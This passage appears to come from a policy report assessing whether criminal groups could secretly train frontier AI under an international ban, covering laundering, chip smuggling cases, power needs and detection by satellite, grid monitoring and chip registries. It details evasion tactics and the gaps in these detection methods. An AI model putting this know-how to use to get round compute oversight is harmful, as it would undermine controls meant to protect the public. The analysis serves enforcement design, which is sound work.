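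| Group | Turnover or holdings | Free to invest | Prices within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading Mexican cartel | perhaps $4 billion a year, from UNODC's total | $0.4 billion a year | $16 million; $0.5 billion with some saving |
| Prince Group (alleged) | $15 billion in bitcoin in October 2025 | all of it, until the seizure | $16 million, $0.5 billion and $5 billion |
| LockBit's main developer (alleged) | at least $100 million over several years | most of it | $16 million |
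| Islamic State in 2014 | $1.0–1.9 billion a year | $0.1–0.2 billion | $16 million; $0.5 billion only with years of saving |
| Hezbollah | more than $0.7 billion a year from Iran | about $0.07 billion a year | $16 million |

### Turning dirty money into equipment

Even a group with enough money would struggle to spend it, because server suppliers do not take large cash payments. Half a billion dollars in $100 bills weighs about five tonnes. The group first has to get the cash into a bank or a cryptocurrency wallet, then move it through enough companies and accounts to hide where it came from, and finally buy the servers in the name of a business that could plausibly want them.

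Professional launderers do this for a fee, and Chinese networks now dominate the trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* attributes their success to matching drug traffickers, who have dollars to disguise, with Chinese people who want more dollars than China's annual limit on currency exchange allows them to buy. A broker collects a cartel's cash in an American city and sells it to a Chinese buyer, who pays in renminbi into the broker's account in China, so no payment has to cross a border. The broker can then spend the renminbi on Chinese goods for export. Because the buyers pay high fees for their dollars, the broker can charge the cartel less than other launderers would.

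Laundering fees vary widely. In one case in the U.S. Treasury assessment, a man who moved money for fraudsters usually kept 20% or more. At 20%, a group would need $625 million in dirty money to buy $0.5 billion of equipment, and $6.25 billion to buy $5 billion of it. That fee could put the purchase out of reach for a group that had only just enough money, but it would make little difference to one with Prince Group's alleged fortune.

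Money launderers could also handle $0.5 billion. American financial institutions linked $312 billion in suspicious transactions to suspected Chinese laundering networks between 2020 and 2024, or about $62 billion a year. Not all of that was criminal money, but $0.5 billion would be less than 1% of the average annual total. Criminals also laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks, according to Chainalysis figures in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

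Criminals already buy electronics in bulk. China-based groups obtained well over $100 million in gift cards through hacking and fraud. Teams in the United States used such cards to buy mostly Apple products, which they gathered in warehouses and shipped to Asia. Cartels also import industrial goods in bulk. In September 2025, American officers seized 300,000 kilograms of Chinese chemicals on their way to the Sinaloa cartel, enough to make methamphetamine worth up to $569 million.

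Phones and chemicals are easier to buy discreetly than AI servers. Thousands of shops sell phones, and a buyer can spread an order across them. Far fewer companies sell AI servers, and a $500 million chip order would make the buyer an important customer, so the seller would want to understand its business. Prince Group comes closer to having what an illicit AI project would need. It had dozens of companies in more than 30 countries, and prosecutors allege that it put stolen money into cryptocurrency mining, which involves running many specialised computers around the clock. Chen allegedly boasted that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". Machines built to mine bitcoin cannot train a language model, but a conglomerate that already buys computers and electricity would have a ready explanation for buying more.

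### What the controls catch

American law requires banks to report transactions that look suspicious. In 2024 they filed 1,246 reports on suspected fentanyl money, covering about $1.4 billion, according to The Washington Times (2025). A report gives investigators a lead, which they may follow months later or never, but it does not by itself stop a payment.

Launderers have also learned to exploit banks' controls. Some couriers who deposit cash for Chinese networks run dozens of accounts under false names and make little effort to stay below the amounts that trigger a report. When a bank warns that it may close an account, they rush to deposit as much cash as they can. The bank then closes the account and posts them a cheque for the balance, which completes the laundering.

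Authorities recover very little of the money criminals make. UNODC estimated in 2011 that they seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in 2016 that authorities confiscated about 1% of criminal profits in the EU. Both estimates are old, but more recent American sentencing data suggest that courts still deal mostly with small sums. In money laundering cases sentenced in 2024, the median loss was $526,000, and 32% of cases involved more than $1.5 million.

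The recovery rate is an average over an enormous number of transactions, most of them small, so it doesn't imply that a group has a 99% chance of getting away with a $0.5 billion purchase. A chip purchase of that size leaves contracts, shipping papers and tax records, and it takes many months, during which a single informant or suspicious bank can lead investigators to the rest of the operation. Investigators would also find the assets in one place, whereas a launderer who buys watches and flats can scatter them across several countries.

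Many criminals hold their cryptocurrency in dollar tokens, digital coins whose issuer promises to keep them worth a dollar each and can block any wallet. After the Binance theft, the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Tether soon raised its count to nearly $1.57 billion and Circle to more than $800 million, according to Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026). The thieves kept about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to block them. A careful group would hold those instead, but anyone can follow the coins' movements on the public ledger, and the group must eventually sell them to someone who can pay a supplier in ordinary money.

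Suppliers have grown warier of cartels in particular. The United States now lists fifteen of them as terrorist organisations, according to the law firm Thompson Hine, which warns companies with Latin American ties that they could be prosecuted for supporting terrorism. A supplier who ignored warning signs about a large order could go to prison, which should make honest suppliers more careful and dishonest ones charge more.

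Large seizures show that investigators can find criminal assets worth billions, but not that they can find them quickly. Prince Group allegedly grew its criminal business for about a decade before the indictment, helped by bribes to officials in several countries. A training run lasts a few months. If buying and installing the equipment took another year, a group could still finish well before an indictment that took as long as Prince Group's.

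The size of the purchase therefore matters more than how well the controls work on average. An ordinary front company could spend $16 million, and a competent launderer would probably get it past the controls. Spending $0.5 billion without drawing attention would take something like Prince Group's network of real businesses, or a government that chose to ignore the spending. A $5 billion purchase would be about as large as Anthropic's short-term computing contracts for a quarter, and even a buyer with legitimate money would struggle to keep it secret.

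## Whether they could obtain enough AI chips

A group with enough money would still have to find someone willing to sell it AI chips, because it could not make its own. Several steps in making these chips each depend on three or fewer companies. ASML, a Dutch firm, builds all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked type that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could run a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years.

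The main alternative to TSMC is the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecast that SMIC's advanced lines would process 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. A worldwide ban would therefore require China to control this second source of chips. But a cartel could not copy either company's factories, so it would have to buy, steal or rent chips, or divert a shipment meant for somebody else.

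A gang that robs lorries could conceivably steal the roughly 330 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP, which fit in 42 standard eight-chip servers. A fast follower's 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers. Stealing that many would take a long series of thefts, and the owners would report each one.

### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips a secret project could already have. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips sold by the end of 2025 (measured in H100-equivalents), they trace 15.7 million to specific companies. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming all the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

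That million is an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, reached only if one group owned every untraced chip. Much more likely, the chips belong to thousands of universities, small cloud companies and other businesses that never had a reason to disclose them. Some of the chips were probably not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. "Unaccounted for" means only that researchers could not identify the owners from public sources, and Nvidia or a tax office might have them on record.

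The bound is also rough, because a chip with a known owner may not be where the owner claims, as several smuggling cases show. The count is a year old, and Epoch expected the world's stock of AI chips to roughly triple in 2026. If the untraced share stayed the same, the one million untraced chips would now be about three million.

The bound is of little use for judging whether a gang has a hidden cluster. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the count makes a secret rival of that size in 2025 very unlikely. But a cluster of 10,000 H100s would be 1% of the million untraced chips and 0.05% of all chips sold, which is too small for any chip census to rule out.

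### What smugglers to China have achieved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best evidence of how many chips people can buy illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

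Epoch reached its estimate in two ways. The first adds up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then subtracts for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scales up for unnoticed smuggling. Epoch's central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling gets noticed, a guess that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each sells, and gives 700,000.

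The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, earlier estimated the total for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Epoch's figure for that year is 169,000. The closeness of the two figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch borrowed much of its second method from CNAS. Trade records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

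The largest prosecution concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Supermicro co-founder and two other men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion of servers as if for its own use. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent many of them to China, including $510 million worth in about three weeks of 2025. To fool Supermicro's auditors, the men allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Surveillance cameras filmed two people moving serial-number stickers onto the replicas before a government inspection.

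In December 2026 prosecutors extended the case to Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, of using his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Bloomberg's reporters had already found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at its sites. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia eventually put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the company finds diversion hard to control because it probably happens at its "customer's customer's customer".

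A criminal group would find it easier to copy Hao Global, a Texas company dormant since 2014. In late 2024 its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, began ordering AI chips and eventually agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $161 million (Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025)). One order, for 2,400 chips from Lenovo, cost $55.6 million. The Wire China found in court documents that Hsu secured it with a $1.5 million deposit, which another company had wired to him two days earlier. He and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions.

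Hsu falsified the shipping papers. In a related scheme, workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", and described the chips as generic computer parts. Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025, a year after the scheme began, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash from the wider network (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*).

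| Case | Chips | Value | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers (alleged) | about 80,000 | $2.5 billion | US officials stopped shipments to the buyer long before the indictment, and inspected its warehouse |
| Megaspeed (alleged) | about 50,000 missing | about $1.7 billion | Reporters compared its imports with Nvidia's list |
| Hao Global (guilty plea) | 7,032 ordered, 1,776 believed to have reached China | $161 million ordered | Prosecutors did not disclose what first led them to Hsu |

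The chip counts in the first two rows are Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch treated the two cases as separate, but the December indictment connects them, so some chips may be counted twice.

In the smallest of these cases, Hao Global is thought to have got 1,776 chips into China. At 35% utilisation, they could perform 10^25 operations in about six months, enough to break every ban discussed here except the two with a limit of 10^27. A shell company with no recent business bought the chips from ordinary suppliers using outside money.

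Some dealers inside China could probably fill a fast follower's order. The Financial Times reported that one of them, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips over about three months in 2025. In late 2024, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers those claims unreliable. Epoch says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If that premium applied to whole servers and their network, 10,000 H100s would cost $750 million to $1 billion instead of $500 million.

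Big orders attract attention. A broker who calls himself William arranged a purchase of 2,400 chips for $120 million, large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff. The chips appear in Epoch's list, which leaves out attempts known to have failed, so the visit probably did not stop the sale.

### Why the comparison flatters criminals

The people who smuggled chips into China had advantages that a cartel under a worldwide ban would lack, most importantly that selling the chips is legal in China. Dealers can advertise there, and a buyer can install the chips in an ordinary data centre, hire engineers openly and call a repair company when something breaks. The smugglers had to hide the chips only until they crossed the border, while a cartel would have to hide its chips from the police for as long as it used them.

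A smuggler's arrest would do much more damage to a cartel than to buyers in China. Epoch expects investigators to detect smuggling more easily than they intercept it, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deliveries. American agents cannot collect chips that have already reached China, but under a worldwide ban, a dealer's records could lead police to the cartel's servers.

The smugglers also diverted chips from an enormous legal trade. Companies in Malaysia or Texas could order thousands of chips without raising suspicion, because the restrictions applied only to certain destinations. If every country restricted large clusters, there would be fewer legitimate orders, and smugglers would find it harder to disguise theirs.

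The cartel would, however, need much less than China imported, since 10,000 H100s are about 1.5% of Epoch's central estimate. A group could also recreate most of the smugglers' advantages by finding a government that stayed outside the ban or chose not to look for violations. The Chinese evidence is therefore a good guide to what a rogue firm could buy under a partial ban. It also suggests that a determined group could get hundreds of chips, and perhaps a few thousand, under a worldwide ban, but it gives much weaker support for 10,000.

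### How a ban would change the supply

A group could most easily build up a secret stock of chips before the ban. Outside the restricted countries, a front company can currently buy chips legally, and the MIRI draft would give owners up to 120 days to register their clusters. The group would have to anticipate the ban, buy early and then not register. Its suppliers would still have records of the sales, and strong reasons to share them with investigators afterwards.

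The narrow supply chain would make a ban much easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system for tracking each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored building. Governments would block transfers to anywhere else by default, and would halt production at any factory they could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even if the ban's limit is low, because there are so few factories, packaging plants and memory makers to watch. Chips could still be stolen in transit, and theft would matter more if fewer chips were needed to violate the ban.

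The supply of chips already sold is harder to predict. A strict ban would idle much of the hardware that developers now use for training and research, which took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. Owners could switch some of it to answering users' questions, but some might be left with expensive machines they could not use, and a few would be tempted to sell them secretly. Criminal and non-state groups might therefore find chips easier to buy in the first months of a ban. Registration is meant to prevent secret sales, because an owner who had declared 1,000 chips would have to explain why an inspector found only 800.

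The illegal supply should then shrink and become more expensive. Chips, cables and power supplies fail regularly in large clusters, and a secret owner could not return a broken server to the manufacturer. It would need to buy extra servers and strip some for parts.

### Renting under a ban

Renting chips would avoid all of this, and it is normal in the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch estimates that the five largest developers together used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so many other companies have capacity that a dishonest customer might rent.

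But those companies operate in fairly few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found that 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and only 30 of those offered the kind of chips AI needs. If those 30 governments required cloud companies to check their customers, the checks would cover most of the legal rental market, though not small private data centres.

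*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews what such checks could do. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, how much power they draw and how much data passes between the chips. Software has used signals of this kind to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The customers in that work were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who were.

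A customer could also spread its work over several cloud companies so that none of them saw a large job. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that each company add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal limit. To catch a customer who used several companies under several names, the companies would have to pool their totals and find out who really owned each account. Banks already do similar work, and their record with money launderers suggests that these checks would stop careless customers more reliably than well-advised ones.

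The United States has no general system of customer checks. A 2023 presidential order told cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when they trained large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs customer checks even to enforce its existing chip rules.

### Registries and location checks

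A chip registry would give every chip a unique number and record its owner from the factory until its destruction. Ansari considers this achievable in the near term because it needs engineering work but no new science. The hair dryer in the Supermicro case shows why the number should not be on a sticker. Nvidia already fuses secret keys into H100s during manufacture, so an inspector could in principle use them to verify a chip's identity, and a non-working replica would fail the check.

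Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, the chip signs the answer with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has copied the key. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, whose analysis Ansari summarises, estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough for the whole system, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

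This method is better suited to enforcing export controls than to finding criminals. It could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was not in Beijing, but not whether the chip was in a registered data centre or a cartel's warehouse in the next town. A chip with no internet connection would not respond at all, which would be suspicious only if a registry listed someone as responsible for it.

The method also does little about the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Some of these chips, including the H100, have suitable security hardware, but the owner would still have to install the software and stay connected, which a secret project would not do. Engineers could build stronger controls into new chips, such as counters that limit how many operations a chip performs or licences that it needs to keep working. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four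 years to develop and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If a ban began soon, authorities would have to find most unregistered chips through sales records, inspections and informants, or by noticing the site where they run.

### American legislation

As of early December 2026, the United States did not require location checks on AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would move toward requiring them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering for inclusion in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

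The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, or chips already abroad that do not change hands. The mechanism need not be a location check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that periodic audits would satisfy the text, and objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand. The alleged Supermicro smugglers prepared for inspections this way.

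The chip industry has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced another proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in April 2025. It would pay people who report smuggling a share of the resulting fines. Rewards could work well against a secret cluster because many people have to know about it. The alleged Supermicro scheme involved company executives, brokers, a shipping firm and whoever supplied thousands of fake servers, and any of them could have reported it. A cartel can frighten its own members into silence more easily than it could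 frighten a server salesman in another country.

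## Power, buildings and the chance of being found

Smugglers can hide AI chips in unmarked boxes, but chips in use need a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about what a fast follower uses, would draw roughly 10 megawatts around the clock, enough to supply about 8,000 American homes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls data centres and chips the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, so anyone looking for a secret project would probably start with them.

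### What a site needs

The 10 megawatts cover the servers but not the cooling. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 30,000 American homes use in a year. Dividing that by the model's 246 million chip-hours gives 1.26 kilowatts per H100, cooling included. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates 1.6 kilowatts, of which 1 kilowatt runs the chip and its share of the server. Globaia's *datacenter buildout* lists an xAI site with 11,470 H100-equivalents at 17.3 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would therefore need 13 to 16 megawatts.

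Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Google's data centre in Omaha has about 199,000 H100-equivalents using 237 megawatts of electricity for computing, before cooling, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by 2028. That would cut the power per H100-equivalent by almost two thirds. But the most efficient designs use liquid cooling, which requires specialised equipment.

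A group that could afford the chips could also afford the electricity. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, power for 10,000 H100s would cost about $9 million to $22 million a year, compared with half a billion dollars for the hardware.

Nearly all of that power turns into heat. At this scale Koopmanschap and Barten expect tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Data centres use an average of 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, according to Epoch AI. At that rate the site would use more than half a million litres a day, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every four or five days.

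The site would also need people on hand, because many repairs are manual, such as reseating a connector or cleaning dust off a cable. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). At the same rate per chip, 10,000 H100s would have one about every five hours. Engineers save copies of the model during training, so a failure or a power cut delays the run but does not ruin it.

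The chips exchange data constantly, so they need very fast links inside the building. One reference design for 8,192 chips uses 292 network switches. The outside connection matters much less, because a single-site run sends little data out of the building while it trains.

### What an armed group's territory offers

Controlling territory would solve one of these problems. A group that governs an area need not fear police, building inspectors or the tax office there, and it can order the local power company to keep quiet.

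The group would still need a continuous supply of 13 megawatts. The public grid is unlikely to provide this in a war zone, but a site can generate its own power. xAI appears to have trained Grok 4 mainly on power from mobile gas turbines, and a group with a gas field might do the same. A group relying on diesel would burn about 75,000 litres a day, assuming a generator produces around four kilowatt-hours per litre. It would need two large tanker lorries of fuel every day for as long as the chips run.

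Foreign governments can photograph an insurgent group's site from space without anyone's permission, and they can attack it instead of sending police. Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Those sites were in peaceful, well-defended countries. An insurgent group would be putting half a billion dollars of fragile equipment in one building, within range of enemies already trying to kill its leaders. Its territory looks like a worse place to train a model than a rented warehouse in a country where the police can be bribed.

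### What illegal cryptocurrency mines show

Illegal cryptocurrency mines are the closest thing to a secret AI data centre that police regularly find. Like such a data centre, a mine fills a building with specialised computers that run day and night. Several governments ban mining or pursue miners who steal electricity.

One of the largest illegal bitcoin mines was in an industrial zone in Maracay, Venezuela, where the authorities seized about 4,000 machines in May 2026. It reportedly drew 8 to 10 megawatts (Miller, 2026, *Venezuela Cracks Down on Illegal Bitcoin Mining Operations*). That would power about 5,000 to 8,000 H100s, so someone did run an illegal computing site nearly as large as a fast follower's. The raid came 11 days after the government reasserted its ban on mining, in a month when national electricity demand reached a nine-year high. Officials had good reason to look for large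 loads, and they evidently found this one quickly.

Most illegal mines are far smaller. DW reports that Malaysia's national utility has detected 13,827 premises it suspects of illegal mining. Mugglehead puts the losses between 2020 and 2025 at about €1.1 billion, or around €80,000 per site. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power stolen at an average site would run about 60 H100s for a year.

The ways in which mines get caught are fairly mundane:

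- In Lampang, Thailand, cables in neighbouring buildings overheated and began to melt, and inspectors who came to look found an illegal connection (Khaosod English's *Bitcoin mining raid uncovers major power theft*, 2026).
- In the Mexican state of Puebla, a large power-line connection helped the authorities find a mine with 300 computers (Mexico News Daily's *Authorities seize 300 computers from cryptomining farm siphoning power from Puebla grid*).
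- In the English West Midlands, a police drone picked up the heat from an industrial unit. The police expected cannabis and found a bitcoin mine, as Meyer (2021) reported in *British cops thought they were busting a pot farm*.
- In Chelan County, Washington, the utility watched for homes whose electricity use jumped and stayed high.

Most of these cases involve theft, which limits the comparison. Miners steal electricity because it is their main running cost, and the theft exposes them. An AI project would have little reason to steal, so a utility looking for missing power would not find the project. But a customer who asks a power company for 15 megawatts has to explain what the power is for, and a government enforcing an AI ban would presumably search harder than one trying to recover unpaid bills.

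The arrests also leave out mines that nobody has found, and some regions clearly have many of these. Russia's energy ministry estimated that illegal mining in the North Caucasus used 300 megawatts, according to a May 2026 report by the news agency TASS that Parshall cites. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, nearly three times the electricity used to train Grok 4. The theft was spread across thousands of sites, each drawing about as much power as 16 H100s. The provincial utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power it sent down each line with the power its customers' meters recorded.

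Criminals can take enough electricity for a frontier training run for years without being stopped if they spread their use over thousands of places. The evidence that they can take that much in one place is much weaker.

### How long the chips would have to run

The same arithmetic gives the cost of a training run and its duration. At 35% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^18 useful operations a second, or 3 × 10^23 a day.

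| Size of final training run | 1,000 H100s (about 1.5 MW) | 10,000 H100s (about 15 MW) | 100,000 H100s (about 150 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 33 days | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 11 months | 33 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9 years | 11 months | 33 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 46 years | 4.6 years | 5.5 months |

These times cover only the final run. If a group used as much compute for research, relative to its final run, as MiniMax, Z.ai or OpenAI, it would need 10,000 H100s for about four to nine years to produce one model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Copying a known recipe would shorten that, but the group would still need the site for some months before and after the run.

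Very long runs also stop making sense, because somebody who starts later with better chips and methods can finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, applies a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

> longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth in chip value for money + growth in efficiency of methods + growth in spending)

Rahman, who works at MIRI, takes today's yearly growth multiples as 1.37 for chips, 3 for methods and 3.5 for spending. The growth rate for each is the natural logarithm of its multiple. The rates add up to about 2.7, so the longest sensible training run is 4.5 months. If a ban slowed growth to 6% a year for chips, 50% for methods and 3% for spending, the longest sensible run would be about 24 months.

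In 740 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations, somewhat fewer than Grok 4's training took in 2025. If a group could not get newer chips or more money, its only reason to delay a training run would be to wait for better methods. The longest run worth doing would then be about two and a half years, which would still leave the group a little short of Grok 4. With 1,000 H100s, it could perform about a tenth as many operations. That would be enough to break most of the proposed bans, but not to catch up with the frontier unless better methods made up most of the difference.

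### What satellite images can reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly from satellite images, if the operators didn't hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, even when they aren't hidden. If operators did try to hide their sites, investigators couldn't confidently rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

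The visible signs of a data centre depend on its size. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A site with 10,000 H100s would probably need cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and for 100 it looks like ordinary air conditioning.

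The figure of 10,000 chips comes mainly from one test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that learns to pick out data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range, and the smallest site it could find might have only a third as many chips as the figure suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the test shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not rule it out below that. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than anyone has published.

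Other weaknesses in the evidence suggest instead that data centres are harder to find. A classifier that finds every data centre in a sample is less useful if it also flags thousands of dairies and cold stores, since somebody has to visit them all. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that AI data centres are unlikely to be distinguishable from other data centres in satellite images and may be mistaken for other industrial buildings. Epoch AI has found data centres that can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside, though it expects such designs to become less viable as chips run hotter. Parshall also says that satellites readily detect sites above 10 megawatts, but the claim comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, so it is not independent evidence.

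Heat images might help to find a hidden data centre. Chips run constantly, so Scher and Thiergart expect a data centre to stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, while most buildings warm up and cool down. The British company SatVu has published a 3.5-metre-resolution heat image of a large bitcoin mine in Texas that shows which parts of the site are active. The mine was already publicly known, so the image is better evidence that satellites can check a suspected site than that they can find an unknown one.

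Open research on locating AI computing sites is improving quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had located the sites of 15% of the world's AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. But the database concentrates on the largest sites, and Epoch AI accepts that it will miss many below 100 megawatts. Epoch AI also usually starts from a news story, a company announcement or a building permit before turning to images of the site, and a secret project would try to avoid all three.

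### What electricity records can reveal

A power company can hardly overlook a customer that uses 10 megawatts, but the load alone does not show what the customer is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that size. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals can use that much power too, and the United States alone has at least 137 legal cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. That is a lot of sites to check by satellite, but a government that wanted to could send someone to every 10-megawatt customer in its country.

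Smaller loads are harder to identify by size, so Parshall also looks at how they vary over the day. Most businesses close at night, and their average power use is about half their peak. AI training operates at full power day and night, so its average is close to its peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90% of peak in a typical month. A utility with ordinary smart meters could flag such steady use automatically and send an inspector.

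Even 16 H100s stand out by this method if they have their own meter. They draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 homes, and Parshall considers it very unlikely that anyone could run them in a house. Sacramento's utility used to report customers to the police at 3.8 kilowatts, which led to a privacy lawsuit. The method works less well if the chips share a meter with a larger business, and the calculations leave out sites that generate their own power. They also assume American utilities with honest staff and good meters. In a country where the power company already loses a fifth of its electricity to theft, another few megawatts might not stand out.

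*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that a data centre has many specialised components besides its chips, so suppliers' records could also expose a hidden one. Someone who sold a 15-megawatt cooling plant to a company with no obvious need for it would probably remember the order.

### Training one model at many sites

Ordinary training is impractical to spread across many small sites, which an illicit group might prefer because one large site is easy to notice. All the chips work on a single copy of the model and share their corrections after every step, which requires connections thousands of times faster than a home internet line.

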